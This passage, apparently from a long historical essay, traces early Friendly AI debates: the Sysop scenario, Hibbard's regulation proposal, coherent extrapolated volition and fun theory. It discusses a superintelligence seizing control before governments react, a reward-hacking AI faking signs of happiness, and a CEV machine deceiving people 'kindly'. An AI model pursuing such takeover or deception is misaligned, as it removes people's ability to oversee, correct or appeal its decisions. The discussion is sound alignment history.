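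Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, argued in August 2001 that the Sysop was an old idea, the enlightened despot, in a science-fiction setting. Such a ruler needs accurate information about what everybody wants. To keep up with a growing society, the machine would have to grow too, until the society either stopped growing or used most of its resources to watch itself. He also thought that some threats might be undecidable, meaning no finite computation could establish whether they were dangerous. He preferred a messy world in which disasters happen and people keep developing countermeasures.

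Atkins replied that the Sysop would only need to be as intelligent as the most complex being under its care. Once it had examined something new, it could store the result, so the resources it needed would stay steady, like those used for electricity or government today. He compared the Sysop to the US Constitution, which prevents certain things without limiting what people build on top of it. He said it could handle undecidable threats by simulating whatever it met and seeing what happened.

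Simulating a program shows only what it does while the simulation runs, so it would not settle Sandberg's undecidable cases. A Sysop that controlled the hardware could instead wait and block a harmful act when somebody attempted it. That would work better for lasers than for torture inside a computer, where the Sysop would first have to recognise the suffering in a mass of calculations. Eugen Leitl, another critic on the list, suggested in 2002 that people estimate the computing power required, since even short-term decisions would mean simulating many possible actions of many detailed minds. Nobody could settle the question without knowing how such minds would work.

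In December 2001 Jeff Bone, writing on SL4, questioned the goal of safety itself. He cited an actuarial estimate that even without disease, ageing or deliberate violence, people would live only about 600 years on average before an accident killed them. He thought a machine could not remove every involuntary risk and might take away liberties by trying, as he believed governments were doing after the attacks of 11 September. Atkins had argued that a Sysop would be worthwhile even if it prevented only a tenth of the bad things that happen. Bone accepted that the goal was noble, but he did not think people could agree on what a "most perfect universe" would be.

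### The withdrawal of December 2001

The Institute began to play the idea down within months. In his reply to Sandberg, Atkins reported that it had removed nearly all mention of the Sysop from its website and now spoke of a "Transition Guide". The new term sounded less like a ruler, but it also had a different meaning, since a Transition Guide might decide against a Sysop.

On 6 December 2001 Yudkowsky publicly abandoned the scenario. Robert Bradbury, an Extropian, had contrasted a world in which everyone could evolve freely with one in which "overlords" granted favours. Yudkowsky protested, in capital letters, that the Sysop had nothing to do with the Singularity, the Institute or Friendly AI, and was one possible outcome under certain assumptions. He ended with "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked." His denial of any connection was an exaggeration, as he had devoted a section of his main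 work on Friendly AI to the Sysop six months earlier.

He withdrew it because he could not get people to understand it. A substantial minority, "including Extropian Elders", kept picturing the Sysop as a tribal chief who might refuse favours or enjoy interfering. He blamed an evolved instinct to distrust any mind that has power over us, since the only minds our ancestors met were human ones, which do interfere. He believed that a superintelligence's motives could be as reliable as a law of physics, which nobody distrusts in this way.

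Yudkowsky still accepted the reasoning in another message he sent the same day. Worley had proposed a "Unix" version, named after the operating system, in which a mindless process would enforce the rules. Yudkowsky thought it less likely to frighten people but also less plausible. He described the Sysop as "a *prediction*, not a *decision*". The scenario was useful because it gave at least one answer to the danger of war between superhuman minds, so he could say that no known unsolvable problem stood between humanity and the Singularity.

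His diagnosis explains the reaction to the word "Sysop" better than it answers the objections. Fehlinger asked about a machine that changes over time and Sandberg about the information it would need, and neither question depends on imagining the Sysop as a tribal chief.

### Hibbard and the missing role for politics

The Institute still intended to build the first superintelligence privately, with no role for governments. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had argued that Congress would choose rules that sounded plausible, such as Asimov's laws, over rules that worked. He did not believe anybody could write a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI and also let a court verify compliance. He preferred to trust that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to solve the problem.

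Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, called this a fundamental error. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on five-billion-dollar computers owned by corporations and governments. These owners would make the AIs value profit or military power, whatever the researchers wanted. He thought only a strong public movement, acting through elected governments, could force them to protect everybody's interests. He also complained that the Institute's guidelines left words such as "valid" and "good" undefined, so a wealthy owner could interpret them as it pleased. The full definition of Friendliness required an AI to understand most human minds in depth. Only a superintelligence could do that, and until the AI became one, the programmers would decide what guided it.

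Yudkowsky replied the next day that there was "nothing to fight over". He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI chosen values could just as easily give it values that represented the whole species, while anyone who lacked that knowledge would destroy the world whatever values they intended. People who fought over an AI's values were therefore "fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He feared accidents far more than selfish owners. He conceded that his theory was incomplete, and called it alarming that he did not yet have the full specification.

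His reply shows that fair values would be no harder to build than selfish ones, but not that a skilled team would choose the fair ones. He relied on character for that, because he found it hard to believe that anyone who mastered the art would use it for something "so small and mean". But Hibbard's case was about researchers who work for somebody else.

Goertzel pointed out during the discussion that much of the dispute was about timing. Yudkowsky expected a hard takeoff, which would leave governments no time to act once it began. Hibbard expected years or even decades between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity. He thought the public would notice the machines and demand action, so the practical choice would be between banning AI and regulating it, and a ban could not work. He also found it hard to imagine a safe Singularity created in secret. Yudkowsky had been willing to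 consider secrecy in 2001. If a project was in a hard takeoff at a time when the news might cause a global panic, he wanted it to call the Institute's specialist in Friendliness, who should tell nobody else, "including me".

Yudkowsky then set a challenge that he said no supporter of regulation had met: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". Hibbard answered on 29 May 2003 with a draft. It required any machine that could learn and perform more than a set number of operations per second to have "human happiness" as its only initial value. He guessed that the limit should be about 10^15, which a single high-end AI chip now exceeds. Experts in human behaviour would train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and the AI would learn to do whatever produced it.

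Hibbard offered two ways to enforce the rule. Under the stricter one, only a government effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project could develop such machines. Powerful chips would go only to inspected computing centres, and the police would use informers to find illegal projects. Under the milder one, private projects could obtain licences but would have inspectors on their design teams. Treaties and an international agency would extend the system abroad, as with nuclear weapons. He admitted that he had no experience of regulation or law enforcement and that professionals would have to improve the plan.

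Yudkowsky objected to making happiness the AI's central value. He wrote that an AI that wanted to see signs of happiness could satisfy itself with a drug or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins", and that it would appear to work until it was strong enough to replace people. Hibbard answered that an intelligent machine would learn what makes people happy in the long run, such as family, freedom and meaningful work, as a baby's simple liking for warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. He said that he valued the happiness in his wife's voice but was never tempted to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

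Yudkowsky had the better of this exchange. Learning more about the causes of happiness makes an AI better at producing whatever its recogniser classifies as happiness, but it does not change that classification. Hibbard rejected the doll because he cared about his wife as well as the sound. He had first published the proposal in a 2001 magazine column, and Yudkowsky explained in 2006 that many researchers had similar ideas but he had criticised Hibbard because his proposal was in print. Hibbard's list of writings, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, includes a 2012 note titled "The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column". In December of that year he became a research associate at MIRI.

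Hibbard's political question remained despite the flaw in the happiness value. Yudkowsky had written that "there is no divine right of democracy" and that Congress could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said that people would have to decide whether they trusted their elected representatives or the Institute. Three years later, Hibbard (2006) returned to the point in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, asking whether the Institute intended to build AI first and take over the world before governments had time to react. If not, he asked how anyone would enforce the Institute's design without governments. In the Sysop scenario, an AI would take control before any government could respond, although Yudkowsky meant the power to belong to the AI and not to the Institute.

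### The end of the rule against interference

By 2004 Yudkowsky had also given up the moral idea behind the Sysop, that nobody should affect another person without consent. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he recalled that he used to rule out "even the smallest nonconsensual touch". He now thought that a world without any such effects would lose much of human nature, including some good parts of it.

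He also saw a practical danger in starting with separate individual domains. The programmers would have to define who counts as an individual and how the domains interact, and if they made a mistake, no individual would have the power to correct it. His hardest case was infants, because an AI that followed only an infant's own wishes might never let it grow into a human adult, which is something its parents want. Humanity could still decide together to give everyone a private domain, but people who started in private domains could not go back and choose again. He therefore proposed that the AI first work out what humanity as a whole would want if it were wiser, and let that answer determine whether there should be anything like a Sysop.

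## Coherent extrapolated volition (2004): letting humanity's improved wishes choose

In May 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that the first superintelligence should begin by working out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought better and had matured further. He called this humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. He refused to specify a utopia himself. He complained that everyone who wrote about AI morality had "Four Great Moral Principles" to program in, and that nobody asked what would happen if the principles were wrong. Even an AI that followed ten commandments perfectly would ignore anything people value that the list left out. He expected to get at least three wrong if he wrote down ten inalienable rights himself.

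CEV covers only one part of Friendly AI, choosing something good for the machine to do. The machine's makers would also have to keep its goal stable while it rewrote itself, and specify the goal so that pursuing it did not accidentally kill everyone. Yudkowsky thought avoiding such an accident was the hardest part. An AI trained to make people smile, for instance, might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The paper gives no method for building a CEV machine.

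### Fred and the two boxes

Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box. His decision is to take box A, but his "volition", as Yudkowsky now used the word, is to take box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Somebody who knows where the diamond is and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him.

Yudkowsky then supposed that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and asked what he would want the code of a Friendly AI to look like. Fred would need years of education to answer. Chance events during those years could turn him into any of several experts, who would write different AIs, and today's Fred might not recognise himself in any of them. But his present wishes still give some guidance, because he wouldn't want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though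 he may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

The AI needs a procedure to get from Fred's mind to his volition, and Yudkowsky called this procedure a "dynamic". It would take a detailed model of Fred's mind, add what the AI knows and Fred doesn't, and predict what he would then want. A procedure could be called a volition-extrapolating dynamic and still be a bad one. For example, somebody could replace Fred with a potted plant in the model and read his wishes from its waving leaves.

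Yudkowsky did not want people to treat one another this way. He thought a friend should go no further than conclusions that Fred would readily accept, because humans predict each other badly and have an evolved tendency to meddle. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his decision. Yudkowsky held that a superintelligence called for different precautions, and CEV depends on this exemption because the AI would sometimes act on conclusions that Fred has never heard and might reject.

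### The definition, clause by clause

Yudkowsky defined CEV in a single sentence, which he called poetic, as "our wish" under a series of conditions. The first, "if we knew more", removes factual mistakes like Fred's. "Thought faster" covers better thinking in general. For example, somebody who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer a simple method using three ropes and a teddy bear.

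The phrase "were more the people we wished we were" deals with desires that people would rather not have. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve hurts others and needs to be stopped. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and invented this explanation afterwards. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky did not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

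The phrase "had grown up farther together" requires the AI to model people who talk to and influence one another, since nobody matures in isolation. The AI should act where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges" and where people's wishes "cohere rather than interfere", meaning that different people want compatible things. It should keep options open where the future depends on decisions humanity hasn't made yet.

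The last two clauses apply the procedure to itself. "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" lets people exclude parts of themselves from the extrapolation. The AI checks whether Fred wants a certain desire to count before it works out his volition. "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" allows the procedure to rewrite or replace itself if people would want that.

The proposal looks circular, because the AI needs a standard of improvement before it can ask improved people what the standard should be. Yudkowsky proposed starting with changes that need no definition of wisdom, such as knowing more facts. The AI would ask the better-informed person what wisdom is, extrapolate in that direction, and ask again until the answer stopped changing, though he did not show that it would.

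### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky suggested three makeshift measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is unpredictability, as when you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse a banana if you got one and complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain your extrapolated volition to your present self. At a short distance, you would agree as soon as you heard the explanation. At a medium distance, you would need long education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious. At a long distance, you would find it incomprehensible.

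Wishes cohere when many people strongly agree, with little muddle or spread, and few strongly disagree. This differs from a majority vote. Yudkowsky remarked that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled preference held by 60%. He gave no formula, so the weights in the following example are invented.

Suppose each person's wish counts for its strength multiplied by its clarity. In a population of 100, 60 people favour a plan with strength 1 and clarity 0.5, for a total of 30. Ten people oppose it with strength 4 and clarity 1, for a total of 40. The other 30 don't care, so the opponents win. If the opponents' wishes had strength 2.5, their total would be only 25 and the supporters would win. The result therefore depends on how the AI compares the strength of different people's wishes, and the paper contains no method for doing so.

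Yudkowsky also wanted a "no" to need less agreement than a "yes". Ruling out a narrow range of possible futures should take little consensus, while steering humanity into a narrow range should take a great deal. Because the test was the range of futures involved, rewording an order as a ban would not make it easier to pass. He also thought that warnings from our remote future selves should keep more of their force than requests. He imagined an 80% chance that those future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

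Such a rule could work as follows, using invented numbers. The AI acts on any wish that scores above 0.5 after three stages of distance. Each wish starts at 0.8. An instruction loses half its score at each stage, and a warning loses a tenth. The instruction to provide cheesecake ends at 0.8 × 0.5³ = 0.1 and fails, while the warning against destroying it ends at 0.8 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.58 and succeeds.

If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI was to call a programmer or shut down. Yudkowsky hoped that humanity as a whole would be easier to predict than any one person. In his example, the AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on something. If it gave each of six billion people an 80% chance of agreeing, and its errors about different people were independent, it could predict the overall share to within about a thousandth of a percentage point. Nearly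 all the uncertainty in his example would therefore come from errors that affect everyone alike, such as a flaw in the procedure, and a larger population would not reduce those errors.

### The starting procedure and the Nice Place to Live

CEV could serve as an "initial dynamic" or as what Yudkowsky called a Nice Place to Live. An initial dynamic is the first procedure the AI runs, to find out what humanity wants. The answer might be a different superintelligence, a legislature, a constitution or no AI at all. A Nice Place to Live is a lasting arrangement that people live under.

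Yudkowsky had confused these purposes when he first wrote the paper. The rules about strength, agreement and distance suit a place to live, but they could trap humanity if they governed the first step. If every rule change requires compromise, people can hardly ever remove the rule that requires it. Two days later he decided that the rules belonged mainly to the Nice Place to Live. He left his original text in place but said that the essay was already obsolete and that he might scrap CEV entirely in 2005.

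Some later writers took this to mean that he had abandoned the idea, but his view changed much less than that. Roger Dearnaley, in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (2025), repeats a claim that Yudkowsky considered CEV obsolete almost immediately. Yet Yudkowsky restated and defended CEV about twelve years later on Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* presents it as the ideal task for a superintelligence whose makers are extremely confident that they can align it. The term is still in use. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, includes it in a short glossary of key safety terms.

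The Nice Place to Live is the closest Yudkowsky came in 2004 to describing a good future. It would have a small set of background rules that work like laws of nature. One such rule today is that as time passes "you will age, become weaker and sicker, slowly lose neurons, and die", and he wanted the opposite. People should be able to learn all the rules in a reasonable time and use them to predict and shape their world, which he thought would be easier to understand than any modern legal system. The AI would not manage the details of anyone's life.

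He wanted programmers to leave all of this out of the initial dynamic, because his ideas about it were guesses and would be hard to remove later. He also expected the arrangement to be temporary, giving civilisation "emergency first aid" and people time to grow up. As they became wiser, their decisions would come to match their volitions, and direct voting could take over. CEV did not guarantee anyone a particular kind of life, whereas the apotheosis of 2000 was meant to give every person unlimited growth, and the Sysop of 2001 equal shares of the Solar System.

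### Guaranteed horror and the Last Judge

Yudkowsky warned that something about the future was guaranteed to horrify people of the present, "no matter how good things get", because moral progress shocks those who have not yet gone through it. Most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000. Future humanity might abandon private property, or upload everybody whether they liked it or not. People who looked ahead and felt disgust would have trouble telling whether they were seeing progress or a malfunction.

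Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge, a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could stop the machine but not adjust the result to their taste. If humanity's volition turned out badly, he would let them try perhaps three starting procedures. Choosing among three would give them log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the future. He wanted them to rethink their whole strategy after a first failure and to be extremely reluctant to try sixteen, which would give them four bits.

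Arbital illustrates the difficulty by imagining ancient Greeks who build a CEV machine. If they inspect its answer, they may cancel a good future because it contains no glorious deaths in battle, but if they refuse on principle to look, they may miss an error that turns the world into paperclips. In 2004, Yudkowsky had not decided whether the theory would require a Last Judge, and he thought one would be hard to set up safely.

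Yudkowsky was harsh towards readers who wanted to discuss what CEV would choose. Nobody yet knew how to build a Friendly AI of any kind, so he compared them to revolutionaries who plan the victory party before there is any prospect of a fight. On the SL4 mailing list, people could point out problems for free but had to donate to the Institute to speculate about what CEV would choose. A $10 donation bought 48 hours of argument, and $1,000 bought a pass until the Singularity.

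### Whether people's wishes would converge

Many critics doubt that humanity has a common will for CEV to find. In *Godseed*, Özkural (2014) wrote that human preferences "contradict wildly and manifestly". He wondered whether a CEV machine would explore other star systems or spend its resources on luxury homes and sports cars.

Yudkowsky expected much of the conflict between people's wishes to disappear under extrapolation, because it rests on factual errors or on feelings that people would disown. He also thought that the wishes of Catholics and Protestants in Belfast cancelled out because they hated each other, while those of Gandhi and Martin Luther King reinforced each other, like the light in a laser, because both men loved everyone. This explains why kind wishes would combine well if most people had them, but it is no evidence that most people would become like Gandhi if they knew more.

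His better reply is that CEV needs only partial agreement. Arbital gives the example of people who all want to avoid being turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should prevent them from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings. If it found no agreement even about the paperclips, its makers should suspect that their method of extrapolation was silly.

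*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) raises a mathematical objection based on a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved that no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting a few mild conditions. Suppose a third of the population ranks three futures in the order A, B, C, another third ranks them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so majority voting produces no consistent ranking.

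CEV does not meet the theorem's assumptions, because it counts the strength of wishes as well as their order and may leave some futures unranked. However, counting strength requires a way to compare the strength of different people's wishes, which Yudkowsky never specified. Leaving disputed futures unranked works when people disagree about pizza, but they may also disagree about who gets the resources of the Solar System. If the AI does nothing about that dispute, the resources go to whoever takes them first.

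Other critics reject the search for agreement itself. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) uses CEV as an example of the assumption that a single coherent set of values lies beneath people's disagreements, waiting to be discovered. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argues that people have the morality of their own culture and no hidden common goal. It discusses Yudkowsky's story about al-Qaeda programmers careful enough to build a safe superintelligence. The programmers ask themselves what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew building one. He would ignore an instruction to follow the Qur'an, so they advise him to extrapolate the wishes of the whole world, and then they follow that advice themselves.

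In the story, the programmers agree with Yudkowsky about the procedure but still expect it to lead everybody to Islam. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* overstates this agreement by claiming that the two sides discover they share a single extrapolated volition. They can agree because nobody knows yet what the procedure will produce. According to Arbital, such agreement is easier before the AI has produced a result, so it could break down once a Last Judge reported one.

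*Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a precursor but drops the assumption of a coherent endpoint. It aims to help people flourish while many groups build and use AI for their own purposes. This approach suits a world with many AI systems better than CEV does, but it does not settle Yudkowsky's question of what a single all-powerful machine should do.

### Goertzel's rival accounts of a good outcome

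Goertzel, who had praised *Creating Friendly AI*, attacked the basic idea of CEV three months before the CEV paper appeared. Yudkowsky was already saying that an AI should be "humane", meaning that it should have the qualities humans wish they had. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) objected that the result might depend on the algorithm used to add up people's wishes. He also distrusted those wishes, because most people would include belief in God among the good parts of human nature and he considered such belief ethically undesirable.

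Ben Goertzel proposed a principle called Voluntary Joyous Growth, under which an AI would maximise happiness, growth and choice. He had rejected happiness alone because it might produce a universe that was one endless orgasm, without thought or life. By growth he meant an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. He added choice to protect people, because an AI that valued only happiness and growth might painlessly replace them with better minds.

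The protection was limited, because when two beings' wills conflicted, the AI would side with the one whose choice brought more happiness and growth to the universe, which might not be the human. Goertzel accepted this. He thought a legacy of voluntary joyous growth was much more important than whether the human race continued for millions of years, though he said he would never act against his own species. The three values also have to be weighted against each other, so his principle has the same problem he had found in Yudkowsky's.

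Goertzel argued that a short, abstract principle was more likely than a messy collection of human values to survive an AI's repeated rewriting of itself. He had no experimental evidence for this. He suggested testing it on simple self-modifying programs, which would help people choose between "AI Buddha" and "AI Big Brother". The Buddha would follow Voluntary Joyous Growth and improve itself without limit. Big Brother would be only somewhat smarter than people, and would keep human life stable and prevent dangerous technology. Under it, like-minded people might live in small city-states with cheap food, power and medicine. Goertzel tentatively preferred the Buddha, but thought Big Brother might be necessary if self-improving AI proved too dangerous.

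In *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), Goertzel answered the CEV paper by replacing Fred's plan to murder Steve with a plan to marry Susie. Fred wants to marry her because she is smart and sexy. The AI finds that she reminds him of his mother, and predicts that a more mature Fred would regret marrying her. By the reasoning the CEV paper applied to the murder, Fred doesn't really want to marry her. Goertzel thought most people would be extremely wary of a machine that told them such things, and added that part of being Fred is finding this out for himself.

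Fred might also mature in many different ways, and the result of averaging all the future Freds depends on how the average is taken. Goertzel had seen a similar problem in experiments with a reasoning program. When he repaired a set of contradictory beliefs one at a time, the program sometimes ended up with beliefs very different from the original ones, even if a consistent set existed close to them. He admitted that this was not quite the same as extrapolating a person.

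Goertzel's alternative, coherent aggregated volition, starts from what people actually choose. It treats each person as having a set of goals and beliefs. A computer then searches for one set that does well on four tests: logical consistency, compactness, average similarity to the sets people already have, and factual support. Goertzel thought programmers could build a simple version with the tools of 2010. They would still have to decide how to average and how to weigh the tests, but he suspected that CEV would require just as many decisions if specified precisely. He later worried that readers confused aggregating with averaging. LessWrong's *coherent blended volition* describes his 2012 revision, which combines different values into a new whole, as a creative person blends ideas.

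Aggregation is easier to build and doesn't have a machine judge Fred's marriage, but it stays close to people's present values. In a society where most people accepted slavery, it would probably produce a more consistent morality that still included slavery, unless evidence undermined the beliefs behind it. CEV was meant to handle that case. Goertzel conceded that aggregation would probably inherit more of humanity's bad side than CEV would.

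Yudkowsky accepted that different starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard. He didn't mind, as long as each led to a good place to live, because a bird chirping at the programmers' window might change the future just as much. *What Values May an AI Learn?* (2026), an introductory essay on alignment, suggests that the AI could run several extrapolation procedures and act only where they agree. That makes the result less dependent on any one procedure, but somebody still has to decide which ones to include, and each added procedure leaves less agreement for the AI to act on. According to the essay, people also often use "CEV" as a placeholder for the right target, with the details still missing.

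### Who gets a vote

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to extrapolate the wishes of everyone alive when it started, and nobody else. Arbital's argument for leaving out animals is that if people ought to care about them, people's improved selves will realise this and protect them, whereas giving animals a vote from the start could not be undone if it proved a mistake. But the programmers could use the same argument to extrapolate only their own wishes and trust their improved selves to care about everyone else. The reply is partly political, in that living people can object to the project and might all settle on "everyone alive" without bargaining because it is a simple rule.

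A commenter on the page doubts that people would settle on equal votes. A rich person might want votes in proportion to present influence, a traditionalist might want to include the dead, and a parent of many children might want to include future generations. Equal votes would also greatly reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved in AI. If the purpose is to prevent a fight, the natural offer is to give each party enough influence that it has no reason to start one.

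Equal votes create another danger if most people are selfish even after extrapolation. Yudkowsky imagined that 80% of humanity might allow anyone with a computer to create conscious beings inside it and torture them. The majority would lose nothing under this rule, so it would pass. He called this "a real possibility" but refused to rule it out in advance, because he thought programmers who adjusted CEV until it gave the right answer would be taking over the world themselves.

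Yudkowsky had softened his position by the time of the Arbital page, where he suggested giving the project's contributors a veto based on their extrapolated wishes. If they vetoed the first result, the AI would try again without the parts of people's volitions that would ignore everybody else if they had the power. If they vetoed that result too, the AI would shut down. This guards against a cruel majority, but it gives the contributors a power that nobody else has.

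Some ways of combining votes also favour a cruel minority. Bostrom had proposed a model in which delegates for different moral views bargain with one another, so that vegans could spend most of their influence on protecting animals. If the bargaining fails, a lottery makes one participant dictator. In 2023 Yudkowsky described an objection by Thomas Cederborg. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create hell for everybody else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the other 99%, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than nothing, so they would give the 1% the entire future in return for a promise not to create hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this ruled out the lottery, and added that anyone who could not reliably spot such problems, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV.

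### Answers that nobody can check

Nobody can compare the AI's answer with what a wiser humanity would want, because no such humanity exists. *Position* (2026) therefore proposes a floor of requirements that the AI must always meet: accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules. CEV already needs accuracy and competence to work out what people would want if they knew more, and people can test both today. Honesty adds a new constraint, because a CEV machine would otherwise deceive people if it concluded that an improved humanity would approve of some kindly deception.

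Yudkowsky had rejected fixed requirements of this kind because the people writing them might be wrong. A floor protects people from errors in the extrapolation, but any error in the floor is fixed in place too. Honesty seems a fairly safe requirement, since people deceived by a machine have little chance of noticing its other mistakes.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) objects that people in an open society must be able to challenge important decisions through procedures they recognise as legitimate. This objection would hold even if the AI predicted everyone perfectly. Yudkowsky wanted a machine that would "shut up and help". He feared that if it argued with people or displayed its reasoning, they would consult their volitions instead of thinking for themselves. He insisted that CEV had no moral authority and that nobody had to change their mind to agree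 with it. But until direct voting began, people who disagreed with what it did to their lives would have no way to appeal.

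## Fun theory (2002 to 2009): what people would do with an endless life

Coherent extrapolated volition would use humanity's improved wishes to determine what a good future would contain. Yudkowsky also had his own ideas about what people might do with a life that never had to end, which he called fun theory. He began it on 25 January 2002, seven weeks after abandoning the Sysop scenario, with the essay *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002). He returned to it in a series of blog posts between December 2008 and January 2009.

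### The fear of boredom

Many transhumanists worried that immortals would get bored. Over a million years, a person might run out of things to do. Greater intelligence could make this happen sooner, because a clever mind quickly recognises a new problem as a variation on an old one. A mind that could watch its own workings might see only a few mechanical steps, repeated endlessly.

Such a mind could switch off its boredom or stimulate its own pleasure centre, but Yudkowsky didn't accept either as a solution. He looked for an activity that could supply infinite fun in infinite time and that people today would recognise as fun. One example was enough, since he only wanted to show that the problem could be solved.

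Yudkowsky's example was solving complex, unfamiliar problems. Somebody who has never seen a Rubik's Cube has to discover deep ideas to solve it, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest alone. The second scrambled cube is less fun because the solver already knows the method. A superhuman mind might find even a four-dimensional cube dull, but he expected it to enjoy problems that people can't understand at all.

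Yudkowsky doubted that abstract puzzles alone would hold anyone's interest for a million years, so he added emotional involvement to his account of fun. Human drives such as hunger already reward people for exploring a range of possibilities. But the number of good meals is finite, and eating is no longer the achievement it was when people had to hunt. He proposed attaching such drives to an ever-growing supply of new problems, so that people would feel anticipation and satisfaction at every stage of solving them instead of one burst of pleasure at the end. Games with many players could engage the social emotions in the same way.

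Yudkowsky thought a mind could reasonably exempt the mechanical steps from boredom. The part of the brain that handles vision, for example, doesn't tire of processing images. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), he extended the exemption to very general activities, such as learning from evidence, and looked for novelty in everything between these and the mechanical steps. But he admitted to "a small unreasonable fear" that once he fully understood intelligence, every problem would look the same to him.

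### How much fun there is

The 2002 essay suggests that the supply of fun grows exponentially as intelligence increases steadily. The number of possible problems grows exponentially with the length of their descriptions. If a description is a string of zeros and ones, there are 2^n strings of length n, and 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^n = 2^(n+1) − 1 of length n or less. That gives 2,047 descriptions of up to ten bits and about two million of up to twenty.

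Most of these descriptions may offer no fun. Some describe the same problem in different words, and others describe trivial or impossible problems. A person can also learn the same lesson from distinct problems. For example, there are nearly 10^100 ways to choose two fifty-digit numbers to multiply, but someone who knows long multiplication has little to learn from any of them.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had no mathematical theory showing that the number of comprehensible problems, or the amount of fun, grows exponentially with intelligence. He relied instead on a comparison with apes, in which people tire of tasks that could occupy an ape for years but have far more tasks to enjoy. This suggests that fun increases with intelligence, but comparing two kinds of mind cannot show how fast.

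He made the more modest claim in *Complex Novelty* (2008) that even if the supply of fun grew only as the square of a mind's size, there would be more than anyone could use before moving on to a higher level. Suppose a mind of size N has N² lessons within reach and learns N of them a year. It will run out in N years, so a mind twice as large will stay busy for twice as long. If the supply grew only in proportion to N, every mind would run out after the same time and would have to keep growing to stay interested.

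A mind with a fixed amount of memory has a finite number of possible states, so in an endless life it must eventually repeat itself, however much fun is available. It can avoid this only by growing forever, which requires unlimited resources. A very long but finite life requires far fewer resources, so the argument for it is stronger.

Yudkowsky took his best example of endless novelty from the theory of computation. The Busy Beaver problem concerns Turing machines, very simple imaginary computers, and asks how long a machine with n states can run before it stops. The answers for one to four states are 1, 6, 21 and 107 steps. When he wrote, mathematicians only suspected that the answer for five was 47,176,870, and an online collaboration proved it in 2024. No single program can find the answer for every n. Yudkowsky thought this suggested, but did not prove, that larger machines keep producing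 behaviour that old insights can't explain. He conceded that an eternity spent studying slightly larger Turing machines might not feel like an adventure. One reader couldn't see how solving another irrelevant mathematical problem was any better than making another table leg.

Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Artificial Fun*, tried to state the question formally. They defined a function that takes a mind and a piece of information and returns "true" if that mind would have fun processing it. The mind must be able to understand the information and must either find it new or enjoy the process, as people do when they return to a favourite painting. The supply of fun is infinite only if the function returns "true" infinitely often, and they wrote, "This we cannot prove." There are infinitely many pieces of information, but a mind might enjoy only a hundred of them. They thought it almost certain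 that some human minds could not have infinite fun.

### Helping people who are never in danger

Yudkowsky worried in 2002 that in a safe world, where nobody needs rescuing, people would lose the chance to do anything important for those they love. Real help requires someone who badly wants something and can't get it alone. He thought games could provide such occasions, such as helping a loved one conquer a kingdom in the online game EverQuest. The help matters only if failure would make the loved one unhappy, so the future would have to keep a little unhappiness or change people's emotions until giving a benefit felt as good as preventing a disaster.

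Yudkowsky was wary of staged rescues. Suppose a person enters a simulation as Scully, from the TV series *The X-Files*, and saves her partner Mulder, whom an AI controls like a puppet. If she forgets that it is a simulation, she may suffer without having consented. If she remembers but changes her emotions so that she still feels desperate to save him, Yudkowsky thought she might be deluding herself. He preferred games with real people. He could accept altruism becoming rare, as long as everybody had the chance to perform at least one altruistic act.

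Yudkowsky had justified his work by the 150,000 people who die every day. If the work succeeded, nobody would have such a reason to act again. He told readers who wanted to save the world that they would never get a better chance than on Earth before the Singularity. In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), he argued that preventing suffering can't give life a lasting meaning because eventually there would be no victims left, so a good future would need other purposes, such as friendship, truth and common projects.

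### The rules of a good future

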